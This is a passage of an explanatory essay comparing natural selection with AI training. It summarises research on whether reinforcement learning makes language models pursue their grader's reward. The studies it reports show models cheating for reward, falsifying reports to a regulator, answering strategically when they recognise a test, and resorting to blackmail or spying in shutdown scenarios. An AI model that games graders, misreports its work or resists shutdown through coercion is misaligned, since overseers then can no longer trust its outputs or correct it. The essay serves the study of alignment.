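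The researchers first tried this on a very simple artificial system that chose from a fixed set of actions. The reward depended on an action's quality, and they varied how closely an otherwise unrelated trait correlated with that quality. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and rarer when they correlated negatively. Selection favoured a liking for sweetness for a similar reason. But the equation only tracks how often a trait appears, so it can't distinguish a goal from a habit.

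### Models that pursue the reward

The versions of OpenAI's o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied seem to have moved towards the outer objective. Late in training, whether they broke a promise depended heavily on what they believed the grader rewarded.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. On three other tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards pleasing the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

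The researchers then made 36 altered copies of o3 at each of four stages of training. The copies covered every pair of authorities from a set of four (the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law) and three features of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, with the preferences assigned both ways round. The grader's influence clearly grew during training on short programming tasks and in the task involving a promise, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets of tasks. In a separate test of honesty, beliefs about the grader affected the late version's willingness to falsify reports to a regulator much more than they affected the early version's.

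Models that had learned to cheat for reward were also more sensitive to the grader. Switching which side the grader favoured changed the original gpt-oss-120b's choices by an average of 33 percentage points. The average change was 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points for the original and 15 for the version that had learned to cheat.

The reasons selection used proxies suggest why people have not come to care about inclusive fitness in this way. Foragers had no concept of inclusive fitness, and their grandchildren arrived decades after the choices that led to them. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text about graders before reinforcement learning begins, and a grader scores each task as soon as it is finished. The models can also infer what a grader is likely to check, and the o3 versions openly reasoned about graders in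 about 30% of transcripts on tests designed to detect reward-seeking. So the same explanation gives some reason to expect that AIs will pursue their training score.

That would not be a success for the developers, because a grader only approximates what they want. A model that pursues the grader's approval may do something the developers would hate if it predicts that the grader will approve. Varying the tasks, as with the coin, may not help, because pleasing the grader earns a high score on every task.

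Tests can also fail because an agent may answer strategically, which is the reason Martin Randall gave for distrusting people's answers about the surgeon. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. This weakens MacAskill's point about testing, at least for models that can recognise a test.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always noticeably increase a model's focus on its grader.

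Reward-seeking can also be confined to particular settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", readily cheated on graded tasks. Elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it they would grade it and making a grader clearly visible.

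This is closer to one of Turner's shards, since signs of grading activate the pursuit of reward, which otherwise stays dormant. It fits neither a simple proxy nor a general desire for reward. If the shard description is right, asking whether a model "is" a reward-seeker may be too crude, because the answer depends on the situation.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a way to measure the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a toy model.

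An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose a model has a special habit for each kind of task, with a weight of 0.1, and a general habit of working out what the grader wants, with a weight of 0.0001. Either habit earns the reward, and each round of training adds 10% to the weight of every habit that would have earned it. After 100 rounds of the same task, the special habit is still 1,000 times as strong as the general one. But if the 100 rounds are split equally among ten tasks, each special habit grows in only ten rounds and reaches about 0.26, while the general habit grows in all 100 and reaches about 1.4.

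In *Physics of RL*, a model that starts out less likely to think about reward needs more varied training before such thinking becomes dominant. This makes Turner's concession about varied tasks more precise, and may help explain why humans didn't evolve to pursue fitness as a goal. Our ancestors faced varied problems too, and pursuing fitness would have been useful in nearly all of them. But a strategy that nobody can think of has a starting weight of zero, which stays at zero however many times it is increased by 10%.

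A model's other starting traits matter for the same reason. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how a model that often reasons in a certain way gives training more chances to reinforce that reasoning, which then becomes more common still. Early training, including training on human text, could therefore strongly influence which motives reinforcement learning later amplifies.

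Selection can continue after an AI is deployed. *Alignment by Socialization* treats the copies in use as a lineage and their users as the environment. Users keep the copies whose choices they reward and discard the others. This is a third way to apply the analogy, with users in the place of natural selection. It suggests that the choices that spread will be the ones users reward in each situation, which may not be the ones they would approve of if they fully understood them.

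### Does good behaviour carry over?

Soares predicts that good behaviour won't carry over to situations far outside training. Experiments on current models can't reproduce the leap in ability Soares has in mind, but they can test whether training in one setting affects behaviour in another.

Training a model on one kind of task sometimes changes its behaviour on others to a surprising extent. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, the model then gave dangerous advice on other subjects and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* reports that OpenAI researchers later tried the reverse, adding a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model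 improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone reduced cheating for reward, and training without any health or science data still improved the model's results on health.

Other training carries over much less. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes attempts to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on the test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test situations were quite different. Stories about well-behaved AIs and documents explaining Anthropic's principles for Claude also helped.

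Chloe Li and colleagues gave two copies of a model different explanations for the same cheese preferences, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*. One copy received documents that explained the preferences by pro-American values, while the other received documents that explained them by affordability. The researchers then trained both copies on identical statements of these preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. The first copy went on to favour pro-American policies, and the second preferred accessible products in unrelated areas such as art and fashion.

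The same researchers then tested models in scenarios where an AI learns that people are about to shut it down and can resort to blackmail or spying to prevent it. Reading the reasons for good behaviour before training on examples had a large effect:

| Average rate of harmful behaviour | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 54% | 68% |
| OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" method | 14% | 48% |
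| Reading the reasons first | 7% | 5% |

In the cheese experiment, the examples fitted two different values equally well, just as the mazes fitted both doors and red things, but the earlier documents determined which value the model learned. Natural selection couldn't do anything like this for people. It gave babies a liking for sweetness, but no explanation that the purpose was to get enough energy.

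However, Li and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, and they looked at only one kind of misbehaviour. A model that has learned good values from documents might still become more focused on its grader during later training, as o3 did. The results also do not show that explanations always work. In humans, knowing why sugar tastes good does not necessarily remove the desire for it.

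### What people can still teach us about AI

The agent that ran past the coin shows more directly that training can produce unintended goals, so researchers no longer need the human case to prove it. But experiments on models usually cover short tasks in worlds that researchers designed. People have had tens of thousands of years to change their surroundings, and much of what now separates their behaviour from fitness depends on their inventions. Nobody could have tested how people would respond to modern contraception before it was invented.

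Byrnes thinks AIs that keep discovering new things could create the same problem for their developers. Whether they do depends partly on how closely people supervise them. Ev left for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their models and retrain them when something goes wrong. The comparison with Ev becomes more apt as AIs do more work that people don't check, or don't understand well enough to check.

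Some researchers expect good goals to carry over *better* than abilities, because it is usually easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. Human history provides some support, since people hated disease long before they could eradicate smallpox.

The hatred of disease kept serving genetic fitness much better than the taste for sugar did, perhaps because people cared about disease itself, so new knowledge helped them fight it. The taste for sugar responds to a signal from the tongue, and new knowledge helped people produce that signal without the calories. Parents' concern for their children seems more like the hatred of disease, if most people would refuse a pill that gave them the feelings of parenthood without a child. For AI, this suggests testing whether a model's goal is a patient's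 recovery or only a chart that looks good to a grader, and repeating the test as the model finds new ways to alter the chart.
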